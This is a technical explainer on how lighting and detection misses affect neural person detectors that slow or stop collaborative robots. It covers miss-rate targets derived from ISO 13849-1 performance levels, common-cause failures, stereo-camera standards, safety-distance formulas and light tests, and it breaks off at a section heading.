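# Adversarial lighting and perturbation robustness of vision models that detect people near collaborative robots

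## How a camera detects people near a robot, and what a miss means

Collaborative robots, or cobots, are industrial robots that work alongside people without a fence between them. Typical examples are jointed arms that pick up parts, drive screws or load other machines. Some installations use a camera and a neural network, a program that learns from labelled example images, to detect an approaching person and then slow or stop the arm. Glare, darkness or a flickering lamp can make the detector miss a person. Adversarial lighting can do the same. It is light whose pattern, colour, timing or position someone has chosen to make a vision model err.

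BSI's *Robotics* (2025), the British edition of the international standard ISO 10218-2, says that only a whole application, including the tool, the workpiece and the task, can count as collaborative. An arm that is harmless with an empty gripper may be dangerous when it holds a blade. The standard does not use the term "collaborative robot", although it is common in the trade.

OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, describes several techniques for protecting people near collaborative robots. With power and force limiting, the robot may touch a worker, but too weakly to injure them. Speed and separation monitoring is the technique that needs a person detector. A sensor registers people as they approach, and the robot slows down and then stops before contact. Integrators, the firms that build robots into production lines, often combine the two, so that the arm moves fast when nobody is near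 and slows to a harmless speed when someone arrives. They also choose the sensor. Joe Falco, an engineer at the US standards institute NIST, told Tech Briefs that it could be a laser scanner at ankle height, a light curtain or a vision system.

Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, give a simple rule for the speed in two working factory cells. Each cell has an outer warning field and an inner protective field. If d is the distance between person and robot, d₀ the edge of the protective field and d₁ the edge of the warning field, then between the two edges the robot runs at this fraction of its normal speed:

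s = (d − d₀) / (d₁ − d₀)

With edges at 1 m and 3 m, the robot runs at half speed when a person is 2 m away and stops when the person is 1 m away. The rule works only if the sensor reports the distance d, which it cannot do when it has not detected anyone.

### From light to stop signal

Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, built a research system in which every step from light to robot can be traced. A camera watches a worker and a KUKA arm at an engine block, and a computer estimates the distance between the arm and the worker, or a particular part of the worker's body. They call it a feasibility study and "not a certified or deployable safety system".

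Light from lamps and windows falls on the worker. Clothing and skin reflect some of it into the camera's lens, which focuses it onto a grid of light-sensitive pixels.

*Illuminance* is the amount of visible light falling on a surface per unit of area, measured in lux. A well-lit office has roughly 500 lux, and direct summer sun about 100,000. A camera records only the light a surface reflects, so dark overalls and a white shirt under the same lamp produce very different pixel values.

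*Exposure* is the amount of light the sensor collects for one image. It depends on the lens opening and on how long the sensor gathers light. Electronic gain then multiplies the signal. Automatic exposure control usually works from the brightness of recent images, so a sunlit doorway can lower the exposure so much that a person standing in front of it is nearly black. After a sudden change of light, the control may take several images to adjust. A long exposure time blurs moving people, since someone walking at 1.6 m/s moves about 3 cm in 20 milliseconds.

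*Dynamic range* is the ratio between the strongest signal a pixel can record and the weakest it can separate from noise. Anything brighter than the upper limit comes out as uniform white, and detail below the lower limit disappears. Later processing cannot restore the lost detail from that image.

*Noise* is random variation in pixel values. Part of it occurs because light arrives in discrete photons. A pixel that collects 10,000 photons on average varies by about 1 per cent from image to image, while one that collects 100 varies by about 10 per cent. Gain brightens a dark image but also amplifies the noise.

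*Near infrared* is radiation just beyond the red end of the visible spectrum. Silicon sensors respond to it even though people cannot see it. The RealSense D435i camera that Bricher and Müller used measures depth by projecting a near-infrared pattern and comparing two infrared views. Sunlight contains a lot of near infrared, while white LED lamps emit almost none. A lux meter measures only visible light, so two scenes with the same lux reading can affect a depth camera very differently.

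The colour image then goes to the neural network. Bricher and Müller compared four networks. SSD draws a rectangular box around each person, Mask R-CNN marks the person's outline pixel by pixel, and DeepPose estimates the positions of the joints. The fourth is a body-part parsing network, which assigns pixels to parts such as the head, upper arm and lower leg. The first three were trained on MS COCO, a large public collection of labelled photographs, and the fourth on a smaller set with labelled body parts.

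None of these networks measures distance, so the software looks up the depth readings at the pixels where the network found a person, discards implausibly small values, and calculates the gap between the nearest body point and an imaginary box around the arm. If the gap is too small, the software sends a speed limit over an ordinary network connection to a safety controller, which passes it to the robot as a safety-rated signal. Only this last step is safety-rated, and the safety controller cannot detect when the neural network has missed a person.

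### The confidence threshold

A detection network gives each candidate it finds in the image a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. The designer sets a threshold, and the software discards every candidate that scores below it. The scores in the following table are invented, but they illustrate a general pattern.

| In the image | Score | Threshold 0.25 | Threshold 0.50 | Threshold 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
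| Worker facing the camera | 0.97 | reported | reported | reported |
| Worker bending over a bench | 0.74 | reported | reported | **miss** |
| Worker half hidden by a pallet | 0.52 | reported | reported | **miss** |
| Worker against a bright doorway | 0.31 | reported | **miss** | **miss** |
| Coat on a hook | 0.61 | false alarm | false alarm | ignored |
| Shadow of the robot arm | 0.35 | false alarm | ignored | ignored |
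| Total | | 0 misses, 2 false alarms | 1 miss, 1 false alarm | 3 misses, 0 false alarms |

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. Production staff notice the false alarms first, because each one can stop the robot, which then has to restart and regain speed, whereas a miss has no consequence until a person is in the robot's way. Staff are therefore constantly tempted to set the threshold too high.

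Lowering the threshold also has limits. A score of 0.9 can be taken to mean that nine in ten such candidates are people only if someone has checked this on images from the same kind of scene. And if poor light has removed the person's outline, the network may produce no usable candidate, in which case a lower threshold does not help.

### What a miss means

A miss, or false negative, occurs when the detector does not report a person who is in the monitored space. The software normally responds as it would to an empty room, so the robot continues at full speed. In Bricher and Müller's cell, full speed was up to 1.6 m/s. They derived limits of 0.05 m/s where the robot might hit a person's head and 0.1 m/s where it might hit the chest or hands. A worker the detector missed could therefore be hit in the head at 32 times the limit.

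A detector's misses can be counted per image or per person. The miss rate per frame is the share of images containing a person in which the detector does not report that person. The miss probability per entry is the chance that someone who walks into the detection zone, the volume the sensor has to cover, goes unreported for longer than the allowed response time. At 30 images a second, a person walking at 1.6 m/s advances about 5 cm between images, so one missed frame does little harm if the detector reports the person in the next. If a detector missed one frame in ten purely at random, it would miss all five frames in a given run only once in 100,000 runs. Misses caused by lighting are rarely random, though, because glare that hides a person in one image will probably hide them in the next. Engineers call such a shared source of error a common-cause failure.

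*Deep Learning for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*, by Duque Suárez, Amaya Mejía and colleagues, describes an older research system that used a depth camera on a laboratory ceiling and a network to find heads from above. The robot ran at full speed while the person was more than 1.55 m away, at half speed down to 0.8 m, and stopped inside that. The detector missed a bare-headed person in 13.5 per cent of frames at 43.5 lux, 25.9 per cent at 320 lux and 32.7 per cent at 613 lux. Duque Suárez and colleagues suspect that it did worse in brighter light because of its training images, which came from an often dimly lit bus station and showed mostly uncovered heads. When the person wore a white helmet at 320 lux, the detector missed them in 70.9 per cent of frames. Each condition rests on a single video of one person with roughly 110 to 190 usable frames, so the exact percentages deserve little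 weight, but they do show that a brighter room is not automatically safer.

Their remedy was a tracker, which predicts a person's position from earlier detections when the detector fails. It can bridge short gaps, but it cannot help with a person the detector has not yet found, as when someone first enters. The choice of statistic can also hide misses. In a 900-frame test of zone assignment, the system reached 97.9 per cent accuracy for the stop zone, but that figure includes all the frames in which nobody was there. When a person was in that zone, the system placed them correctly in 91.5 per cent of frames.

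### What Bricher and Müller measured

Bricher and Müller measured their system's delay by having the robot controller switch on a light bulb and timing how long it took for the vision software to detect the flash and process the image, and for the arm to slow down. The delay was longest when the flash came just after the camera had taken an image, because most of the processing then had to run twice. To check the position estimates, they compared each network's output with that of a marker-based motion capture system while one person stood, sat, walked, gestured and lifted a box.

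| Method | Longest delay | Distance a person walks meanwhile | Estimated depth error | Time for the screwing task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box around the body (SSD) | 370 ms | 592 mm | 399 mm | 24.8 s |
| Body outline (Mask R-CNN) | 559 ms | 894 mm | 334 mm | 25.6 s |
| Joint positions (DeepPose) | 305 ms | 488 mm | 206 mm | 22.8 s |
| Body-part outlines | 812 ms | 1,299 mm | 151 mm | 22.8 s |

The same task took 27.0 seconds with a conventional laser scanner, so the best networks cut the time by about 15 per cent. This saving is the practical reason to recognise body parts, and it is possible because the robot may move faster near a thigh than near a head.

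Designers can compensate for delay and position error by adding distance between the person and the robot. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021) set out the standard formula for the protective separation distance in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*. The formula has terms for the movement of the person and robot, braking, how far a body part can intrude before detection, and measurement uncertainty, but no term for a person the sensor never reports.

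Bricher and Müller counted such failures, defined as no prediction at all or a depth reading outside 0.5 to 8 m. Mask R-CNN had none, to the nearest per cent, in any of the whole-body tests. SSD also had none while the subject stood or sat, but failed in 7 per cent of samples both when the subject walked past at 5.5 m and when the subject lifted boxes at 3.5 m. Failures were more common for individual limbs. DeepPose lost the right upper arm in 31 per cent of samples with the subject standing only 2.5 m away, and the body-part network lost the left lower arm in 41 per cent when a seated subject stretched out both arms at 5.5 m. The tests used one person and about 1,000 samples per measurement, so a result of zero gives very little information about rare misses. They varied posture, distance and movement, but not lighting.

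### Recognising people and reporting any object

A conventional safety sensor solves an easier problem because it does not have to decide what an object is. A light curtain sends beams across an opening and triggers when something interrupts one. A laser scanner sweeps a plane with its own infrared pulses and times the reflections. An unusual posture or an unfamiliar helmet therefore does not affect these sensors the way it can affect a network that has learned what people look like. Some safety camera systems also monitor a volume for any intruding object, and OSHA lists safety vision systems alongside scanners, light curtains and pressure mats.

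The drawback is that the robot sometimes stops unnecessarily. Himmelsbach and colleagues point out that scanners and safety cameras treat a driverless transport vehicle like a worker, and propose telling the two apart so that the robot can keep working when only a vehicle passes. This improves efficiency but introduces a new kind of error, because the system can mistake a person for a vehicle and relax its limits.

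Certified protection today comes mainly from sensors that detect any object, especially laser scanners, while networks that recognise people mostly assist or improve efficiency. The two factory cells that Bajrami and colleagues studied are typical. A laser scanner slows and stops the robot. The camera and its pose network only record where people tend to stand over several shifts and suggest a better size for the protective field, which a safety engineer then reviews. In one cell the suggestion cut the safety distance from 1.744 m to 1.435 m, and productivity across both cells rose by 9 per cent. If the network misses someone, the suggestion gets worse but the scanner still stops the robot, and the companies would not have allowed the camera into a working cell without that safeguard.

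The same division between certified and uncertified detection appears outside factories. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026) describes trials of cleaning robots in which visual detection usually worked but missed the leg of a charcoal grill. Without a safety-rated camera, the collision avoidance remained "non-certified, purely functional". In a separate trial, a robot with a certified laser scanner detected the test objects and stopped in time.

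Researchers are trying to use learned models to protect people near robots. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) presents a network that predicts from 3D measurements where a collision could occur and switches the robot between normal speed, reduced speed and a protective stop. The motivation is that scanners are often too cautious in cramped workspaces. Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026) argue in *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* that vision-based pose estimators lack the statistical guarantees that certification requires, so they add calculated error bounds. Their bound on dangerous failures holds for conditions like those in their test data, so it does not cover lighting unlike anything in that data. They describe the bound as necessary but not sufficient for certification at the level they aimed for.

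## Setting the false-negative target

An engineer derives the acceptable miss rate from the safety function's required performance level, which sets a budget of dangerous failures per hour. Dividing that budget by the number of entries per hour gives a miss probability per entry, and a further step gives a miss rate per frame. This calculation depends heavily on the assumption that a miss in one frame does not make a miss in the next more likely, which is often false when lighting causes the misses.

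### The budget per hour

ISO 13849-1, the main standard for safety-related machine controls, grades safety functions from PL a to PL e. Each grade has a range of PFH, the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour.

| Performance level | PFH | Average time between dangerous failures in continuous running |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | 1 to 11 years |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 years |
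| c | 10⁻⁶ to below 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

Even if each robot cell has long intervals between dangerous failures, a large group of cells can have several a year. A thousand cells that each run 4,000 hours a year accumulate 4 million hours, so at 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour they would have about four a year in total.

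A designer can find the required level with a risk graph, which combines the severity of the possible injury, how often people are exposed and whether they can get out of the way. If the injury could be serious and exposure is frequent, the required level is PL d when a worker has a realistic chance of avoiding the robot, and PL e otherwise. For robots, the 2011 edition of ISO 10218 made PL d the default, with a structure in which a single fault does not disable the safety function. The 2025 edition treats safety functions individually, but PL d remains the usual level for speed and separation monitoring. The examples below therefore use the upper limit of PL d, 10⁻⁶ per hour. A low PFH alone is not enough to meet PL d, because ISO 13849-1 also has requirements for structure and software.

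### What PFH leaves out

PFH was built for hardware that breaks. A technical report with calculation formulas, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2026), shows what goes into the number:

- the mean time until each channel fails dangerously;
- the diagnostic coverage, which is the share of dangerous faults that built-in tests find;
- the common-cause factor β, which is the share of failures that hit both channels together;
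- the mission time, meaning the planned service life.

The simplified procedure in ISO 13849-1 fixes β at 2 per cent and the mission time at 20 years. The formulas assume constant failure rates, so a component is as likely to fail in one hour as in any other.

A camera in perfect working order can miss a worker in dark overalls against a bright doorway, and it will probably do so again the next day when the sun is in the same place. Safety engineers call this a systematic failure because it results from the design and the conditions rather than random wear. A miss also requires someone to be present, whereas a circuit can fail in an empty hall. A detector's electronics could therefore have a PFH of 10⁻⁷ while its network missed one in ten people who entered.

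The IEC, the international standards body for electrical equipment, has identified the same gap. Its draft standard for safety sensors, *Safety of machinery* (2026), warns that the general standards for control systems give too little guidance on sensors that cannot detect the specified object in certain environments.

Engineers disagree about whether an hourly limit can apply to a model's misses. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) derives such a limit for an emergency braking system that has to recognise a sign. The system examines several images and confirms the sign only after detecting it in a minimum number of them. The designers choose that minimum and the permitted miss probability per image so that the chance of not confirming the sign stays below the numerical safety objective for an undetected sign. Berk et al. (2017) also work from an hourly figure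 for vehicle sensors such as lidar and radar, with an example target of less than one safety-relevant perception error in 10⁸ hours on average. Their method allows for redundant sensors making errors at the same time.

Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues take the opposite view in *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*. They work at the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS on a detector that stops a robot arm for people but lets it run when a driverless transport vehicle passes. They assign a performance level to the learned component, yet consider it "impossible to derive definite safety requirements" for the model's performance. They argue that nobody can write down in advance everything that makes an image show a person, so the training data must replace part of the specification. Test results from an opaque model are also limited and open to interpretation.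 They propose repeated rounds of data collection, testing and improvement, supported by qualitative arguments.

An engineer can set the target without knowing how the network works, by dividing a failure budget by a number of entries. The objection that this is impossible has more force against the measured miss rate that the engineer later compares with the target. That rate depends on the mix of people, clothing, postures and light, and a new lamp can change it. It therefore means little until someone has stated the lighting envelope, the range of light within which the detector must work.

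Fire and gas protection offers a practical compromise. As *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (2025) explains, a technical report in that field keeps sensor coverage as a separate number beside the probability that the equipment has failed. A gas detector in perfect order is useless if the gas never reaches it. The same bookkeeping works for a robot cell:

H ≈ PFH + D × m

Here H is the total number of dangerous failures per hour, PFH covers the hardware, D is the number of entries per hour and m is the miss probability per entry. The hourly budget limits H, and the engineer reports both terms. Calling H a PFH would mislead readers who expect a PFH to describe component failures.

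### From an hour to one entry

Suppose people enter the detection zone ten times an hour, and leave the hardware term aside for the moment. The limit is then

m < 10⁻⁶ / 10 = 10⁻⁷

or one missed entry in ten million. In practice the camera, safety controller and robot brakes use up part of the budget. If their combined PFH is 4 × 10⁻⁷, only 6 × 10⁻⁷ remains for misses, and the limit falls to 6 × 10⁻⁸ per entry.

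The number of misses per hour depends on the entry rate as much as on the detector. If a detector has a miss probability of 10⁻⁷ per entry, a cell with one entry an hour has 10⁻⁷ misses per hour. At a busy packing station with 60 entries an hour, the same detector produces 6 × 10⁻⁶ misses per hour, which is six times the budget of 10⁻⁶. A manufacturer therefore cannot honestly quote misses per hour without giving an entry rate, and an integrator has to count entries in the actual cell, including brief ones such as leaning in to free a jammed part.

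A late detection also counts as a false negative, because the IEC draft defines a failure to danger as an inability to perform the safety function within the stated response time.

Most misses hurt nobody, because the robot may be idle or the worker may step aside. But the risk graph that led to PL d already includes exposure and avoidance, so subtracting the harmless misses here would count those factors twice.

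### From one entry to single frames

If the detector has n frames in which to report a person, misses each with probability p, and the misses are independent, the probability of missing the person in all of them is

m = pⁿ

If three independent frames each have a 1 per cent miss rate, the probability m that all three miss is 0.01³ = 10⁻⁶, ten times the limit of 10⁻⁷. At ten entries an hour, this gives 10⁻⁵ misses per hour, which is in the range of PL a. A fourth independent frame would reduce m to 10⁻⁸ and meet the target.

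Now suppose that a tenth of the misses share a cause that affects every frame of the entry, such as a low sun behind the person. An approximation borrowed from hardware reliability is

m ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

With β = 0.1 and p = 0.01, the shared part is 10⁻³ and the independent part for three frames is only 7 × 10⁻⁷. The total is about 10⁻³ per entry, or one missed person every 100 hours.

| Frames available | m if frames are independent | m if a tenth of misses share a cause | Highest p that meets 10⁻⁷ if frames are independent |
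|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² | 10⁻² | 0.00001% |
| 2 | 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻³ | 0.03% |
| 3 | 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 0.46% |
| 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 1.8% |
| 5 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 4.0% |

The third column hardly changes after the second frame, because extra frames reduce only the independent part of the miss probability. Even if only 2 per cent of misses had a shared cause, as ISO 13849-1 assumes for hardware channels, the miss probability would be 2 × 10⁻⁴ per entry, or 2,000 times the limit. No more than one miss in 100,000 could have a shared cause if the system is to reach 10⁻⁷ with a frame miss rate of 1 per cent.

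A shared cause can make missed entries much more likely without blinding the camera completely. In the helmet test by Duque Suárez and colleagues, the detector missed 70.9 per cent of frames. If 99 per cent of entries were easy, with a frame miss rate of 0.3 per cent, and the other 1 per cent involved a helmet and light as unfavourable as in that test, the average miss rate would still be about 1 per cent per frame. But the difficult entries alone would contribute 0.01 × 0.709³, or 3.6 × 10⁻³ per entry, which is 3,600 times the 10⁻⁶ calculated from the average. This happens even if the frames within each entry are independent. The proportions are invented, but any detector with a few bad conditions will show the effect, and a test report that gives only the average will hide it.

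Independence is more plausible when the detectors differ. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023) examines driverless freight trains, where one detection module misses an obstacle with a probability between 0.0016 and 0.005. The design combines three modules and brakes as soon as they disagree, so the train fails to brake only if all three miss. Multiplying their miss probabilities puts the chance of this between 4 × 10⁻⁹ and 1.25 × 10⁻⁷. The calculation treats the modules as independent because their training and software differ. But the same trained software processes successive frames from one camera, and even different modules can be exposed to the same glare.

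The figures above assume that a single hit stops the robot. Designers often require two hits, because one-frame false alarms stop production. If two of three frames must contain a hit, the miss probability at 1 per cent per frame rises from 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁴, even if misses are completely independent. If false alarms also occur independently in 1 per cent of frames, the chance of a false stop in those three frames falls from 3 per cent to 0.03 per cent. As with the detection threshold, reducing false alarms increases misses, and a confirmation rule can add far more misses than the designer notices.

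The target per entry does not cover someone who stays in the zone. At 30 frames per second, a person who works beside the robot for ten minutes appears in 18,000 frames. If the software treats three consecutive misses as an empty zone and misses 1 per cent of frames, the robot has about a 1.8 per cent chance of starting up during the visit, again assuming that misses are independent. The designer needs either a separate target for continued presence or a restart that someone has to trigger by hand after checking the zone.

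### The five-sigma figure for stereo cameras

An official figure exists for camera-based protection, but it is defined for detecting a test piece rather than a person. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Safety of Machinery* (2024), which is identical to IEC TS 61496-4-3:2022, covers protective devices that measure distance with two or more cameras. Such a device must detect the test piece with a probability of at least 1 − 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ throughout the detection zone, which allows at most about one failure in 3.4 million. For whole-body detection, the test piece is a sphere up to 200 mm in diameter on a thin rod.

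The number comes from errors in measuring position. Imagine the sphere exactly on the border of the zone. The camera's distance readings scatter around the true value, so half of them place the sphere inside and half outside, and the probability of detection is only 0.5. The supplier therefore adds a tolerance zone around the outside and counts readings that fall there as detections too. If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the tolerance zone is k standard deviations wide, the probability that a reading still falls outside is

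1 − Φ(k)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The result is 0.16 for k = 1, 0.0013 for k = 3 and 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ for k = 5. The calculation uses one tail of the distribution because only an error that moves the person away from the robot is dangerous.

To determine σ, the tester takes about 1,000 readings of a grey test piece in front of a grey background, with the piece in a corner of the image and at the greatest operating distance. The tolerance zone must also include any constant offset, so a camera with σ = 10 mm that reads 15 mm too far would need a zone of 50 + 15 = 65 mm. According to the annex with this derivation, the probability "is not related to the probability of faults".

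Even for stereo cameras, the tail is an extrapolation. A thousand readings are enough to estimate σ, but too few to measure how often an error of one in 3.4 million occurs. If one reading in a thousand were wildly wrong, perhaps because the software had matched the wrong points in the two images, the true failure probability could be more than 3,000 times the required one. A test of 1,000 readings would still have a 37 per cent chance of containing no such outlier. Without the assumption of a normal distribution, Cantelli's inequality guarantees only that at most 1 in 26 readings lies more than five standard deviations from the mean on one side.

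The figure does not apply to a neural person detector, which typically fails by not detecting the person at all. A missed detection has no position error and therefore no σ. Widening the tolerance zone does not help, because the software does not respond to an undetected person wherever the zone's border lies. The specification also excludes the complex classification of objects, which is what a person detector does.

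The method would also fail if it were applied to confidence scores by requiring the average score to lie five standard deviations above the threshold. Scores have fixed limits and often cluster near the top with a long tail of difficult cases, and images of different people in different light are not repeated measurements of one quantity. Bricher and Müller's box-drawing network failed in 7 per cent of samples when the subject walked past at 5.5 m, which would be about 1.5 sigma on a normal curve.

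A miss probability of 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ per entry would not meet the target in the worked example either, because ten entries an hour would give 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ misses per hour, nearly three times the PL d budget. This is less of a problem in a stereo device, because the figure describes one reading of an object at the border. At 30 frames per second, a person walking at 1.6 m/s is about 53 mm further inside by the next frame, which is more than five sigma if σ is 10 mm.

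The method remains useful for part of a neural system. Once the network has found a person, the software estimates how far away they are, and engineers can measure the error in that estimate. They can set a tolerance zone for it, provided they examine the tail of the error distribution rather than assume a normal curve. The probability of finding the person at all needs a separate test.

### Decision probabilities in IEC 62998-1

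IEC 62998-1, which covers safety sensors in general, fits person detectors better. The published version, IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2019), is a technical specification. The 2026 draft that will replace it explicitly includes sensors that classify people or distinguish them from other objects. Both versions define performance classes for sensors and match them to the levels of safety performance used for control systems.

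The two versions also set minimum decision probabilities for high demand rates. Decision probability is the probability that a yes-or-no output, such as "person present", is correct. For a measured distance, the counterpart is coverage probability, the probability that the true value lies within the stated uncertainty. The minimum for each class is in the licensed text, and an assessor has to take it from the edition that applies to the sensor. The stereo figure of 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ measures something different, so it cannot replace that minimum.

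The approach partly resembles the calculation above. Both versions have an annex listing the demand rates used to calculate limits on detection loss caused by the environment. The permitted loss therefore depends on how often the function has to act, and the committee treated it as something that can be quantified.

A companion specification, IEC TS 62998-3 (IEC, 2023), extends the scheme to machine learning. Manufacturers may determine the decision probability from their detection test results, and algorithms that supply it have to stay within the limits in part 1. A network's confidence score does not qualify as a decision probability merely because it lies between 0 and 1.

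An assessor also has to check whether the probability includes decisions about an empty floor, because the safety target concerns the probability of a correct decision when someone is there. Empty-floor decisions raised the overall accuracy in the zone test by Duque Suárez and colleagues.

The 2019 specification will remain the published version for some time. According to the project entry for IEC's *Safety of machinery*, the new standard was approved for registration as a final draft on 15 May 2026, and the next listed date is 26 February 2027. Its requirements may still change before publication.

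### What each extra frame costs in distance

Waiting for more frames takes time, and a person keeps walking. The stereo specification uses this formula for devices that detect objects between 55 and 200 mm across:

S = 1,600 mm/s × T + 850 mm

S is the minimum distance between the hazard and the detection zone, and T is the time from a person's entry until the robot has stopped. The speed of 1,600 mm/s is a walking pace, and 850 mm allows for an outstretched arm. With T = 0.5 s, S is 800 + 850 = 1,650 mm. Each extra frame of delay at 30 frames per second adds 1,600 / 30, or about 53 mm, to S.

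This formula follows the 2010 edition of ISO 13855, the standard for positioning protective devices. DGUV, the umbrella organisation of Germany's statutory accident insurers, compares it with the current edition in DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026). The new formula is

S = K × T + D_DT + Z

The walking speed K is still 1,600 mm/s, and the reaching distance D_DT is still 850 mm for a sensor that cannot reliably detect an arm. The main addition is Z, which combines supplements for position uncertainty, misleading reflections, the distance an object must intrude before the sensor detects it, and other effects. The stereo specification already adds a tolerance zone and the size of the test piece to S, so the full distance was always more than 1,650 mm.

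A DGUV example uses 50 mm of position uncertainty and an object size of 200 mm. Using the same values here adds 250 mm, bringing the total to 1,900 mm.

| Extra frames at 30 per second | Stopping time T | Older formula, without supplements | Current formula with Z = 250 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 s | 1,650 mm | 1,900 mm |
| 1 | 0.53 s | 1,703 mm | 1,953 mm |
| 3 | 0.60 s | 1,810 mm | 2,060 mm |
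| 6 | 0.70 s | 1,970 mm | 2,220 mm |
| 15 | 1.00 s | 2,450 mm | 2,700 mm |

Six extra frames add 320 mm to the safety distance, which would cancel the 309 mm reduction in one of the factory cells studied by Bajrami and colleagues.

The supplements can be larger for a neural detector. The four networks that Bricher and Müller tested had estimated depth errors of 151 to 399 mm, well above the 50 mm in the example. Also, only frames that the network has processed count. If it processes five frames a second, each additional frame takes 200 milliseconds and adds 320 mm to the required distance, however fast the camera is.

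A sensor that detects arms can stand much closer. In DGUV's example with T = 0.3 s, reducing the detectable object size from 70 to 55 mm shortens the distance from 1,450 to 973 mm. The sensor can then typically detect the upper arm, so only the forearm and outstretched hand can reach through the zone unnoticed. A designer who claims this reduction has to meet the miss target for arms as well as for whole people. This is much harder for current networks, as the missed limbs in Bricher and Müller's measurements showed.

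The camera can gain some frames without extra distance if it covers the area beyond the detection zone. A person who is visible for the last 2 m before the border is in view for 1.25 seconds, or about 37 frames at 30 per second. The designer can count on these frames only where people have to approach in full view, not where they can step out from behind a pallet or through a door.

Frames taken 33 milliseconds apart also show almost the same scene in almost the same light. Spacing them further apart makes their errors less similar, but each extra second of waiting adds 1.6 m to the safety distance, so waiting out two seconds of glare would add 3.2 m.

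## Defining the lighting envelope

A target for missed detections, such as 10⁻⁷ per entry, applies only within a stated lighting envelope. The envelope has to specify both the range of light and the behaviour required outside that range. The closest precedent for a neural person detector is the stereo camera specification that contains the five-sigma figure. It is useful for its treatment of light but not for its test objects.

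### Inside and outside the limits

That specification, IEC TS 61496-4-3:2022 in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, requires the device to continue in normal operation from 100 to 1,500 lx, which means that it detects correctly and does not stop the machine without cause. Outside those limits, down to complete darkness and up to direct sunlight, the device may stop the machine needlessly, but it must not fail to danger by letting the machine run when it should have stopped. A supplier who claims other limits, such as 50 or 3,000 lx, must test at those limits.

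When light is outside the limits, a device can meet the requirement either by continuing to detect people or by stopping the machine. A camera that stops the robot whenever the lamps fail is therefore safe, although production cannot continue in the dark.

The second part of the rule matters even where the light is nearly always good. Suppose a cell runs 4,000 hours a year and the detector misses everyone during one minute of unusual glare. If people enter at a steady rate, one entry in 240,000 falls within that minute. Even if the detector is perfect for the rest of the year, the average miss probability is about 4.2 × 10⁻⁶ per entry, or 42 times the limit of 10⁻⁷.

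Making a robot stop in bad light is harder with a neural network than with stereo vision. A stereo camera loses its distance readings in the dark, including those of the floor, so the designer can program the robot to stop when they disappear. A neural person detector usually outputs no detections for a black image, just as it does for an empty room, so another part of the system has to detect that the image is unusable.

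### The light tests for stereo cameras

The specification lists 17 light tests. The table below combines those that differ only in the type of fluorescent lamp. The test object is a white or grey piece in front of a grey background.

| Light | Level and position | Test piece | Required behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low room light | 100 lx | grey | normal operation |
| Moving filament lamp | 1,500 lx on the background | white | normal operation |
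| Shadow edge | 1,500 lx beside a shadow of 750 lx or less | white | normal operation |
| Flashing beacon | at least 2 m above the background | white | normal operation |
| Filament lamp | 1,500 lx on the camera | white | normal operation |
| Fluorescent lamps, mains and high frequency | 750 lx on the camera | white | normal operation |
| Moving filament lamp | 3,000 lx on the background | grey | no failure to danger |
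| Filament lamp | 3,000 lx on the camera | grey | no failure to danger |
| Fluorescent lamps, mains and high frequency | 3,000 lx on the camera | grey | no failure to danger |
| Laser pointer | moving dot, up to 5 mm wide, on the background | grey | no failure to danger |
| Laser pointer | 0.7 to 1 mW, aimed at the camera | grey | no failure to danger |
| Flashing beacon | 3 m from the camera | grey | no failure to danger |
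| Pattern projector of an identical device | on the background | grey | no failure to danger |
| Fading light | from 100 lx down until the device signals a stop | grey | no failure to danger |
| Direct sunlight | 100,000 lx on the background | none prescribed | no failure to danger, shown by analysis or test |

The moving lamp sweeps its beam across the background at 0.1 to 1.0 m/s, passing through the centre and corners of the detection zone. For the shadow test, the tester holds a ball in front of the lamp. Its shadow must be larger than the smallest object the device has to detect, but cover less than half of the zone's area on the background. Room light during the interference tests is normally between 50 and 300 lx, and the levels in the table include this light.

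Testers measure the light at either the background or the camera, with the meter in a fixed position so that another laboratory can repeat the test. The background reading measures light that changes the scene, while the camera reading measures light that can enter the lens and spread across the image.

Some of these tests resemble those for light curtains. The light-curtain standard, published by the Bureau of Indian Standards (2023), also requires that the device not fail to danger under filament and fluorescent lamps at 3,000 lx or under a flashing beacon. The stereo specification adds tests at 100 lx and with fading light because many cameras depend on room light, whereas a light curtain supplies its own and is not impaired by a dark hall.

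The levels leave a large gap between 3,000 lx, where the last lamp tests take place, and 100,000 lx, where the supplier may rely on analysis. Sunlight through a factory window can easily fall in that gap, at 20,000 lx. Analysis is reasonable for stereo vision, because an engineer can calculate when pixels saturate and how much contrast the matching software needs. Nobody can similarly calculate what a trained network will output at 20,000 lx. A detector could even pass at 1,500 and 3,000 lx but fail at 2,000 lx because the sun casts an unfamiliar shadow. An envelope for a neural detector therefore has to rely more on tests, including tests between the limits.

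None of the listed lamps is an LED, although LEDs now light many factories. The specification also requires suppliers to tell users about influences it does not cover, such as weld splatter, infrared remote controls and different types of fluorescent lamp. A cell with dimmed LEDs and welding nearby needs further tests even if it uses a conventional stereo camera.

### Test pieces and the low-contrast setup

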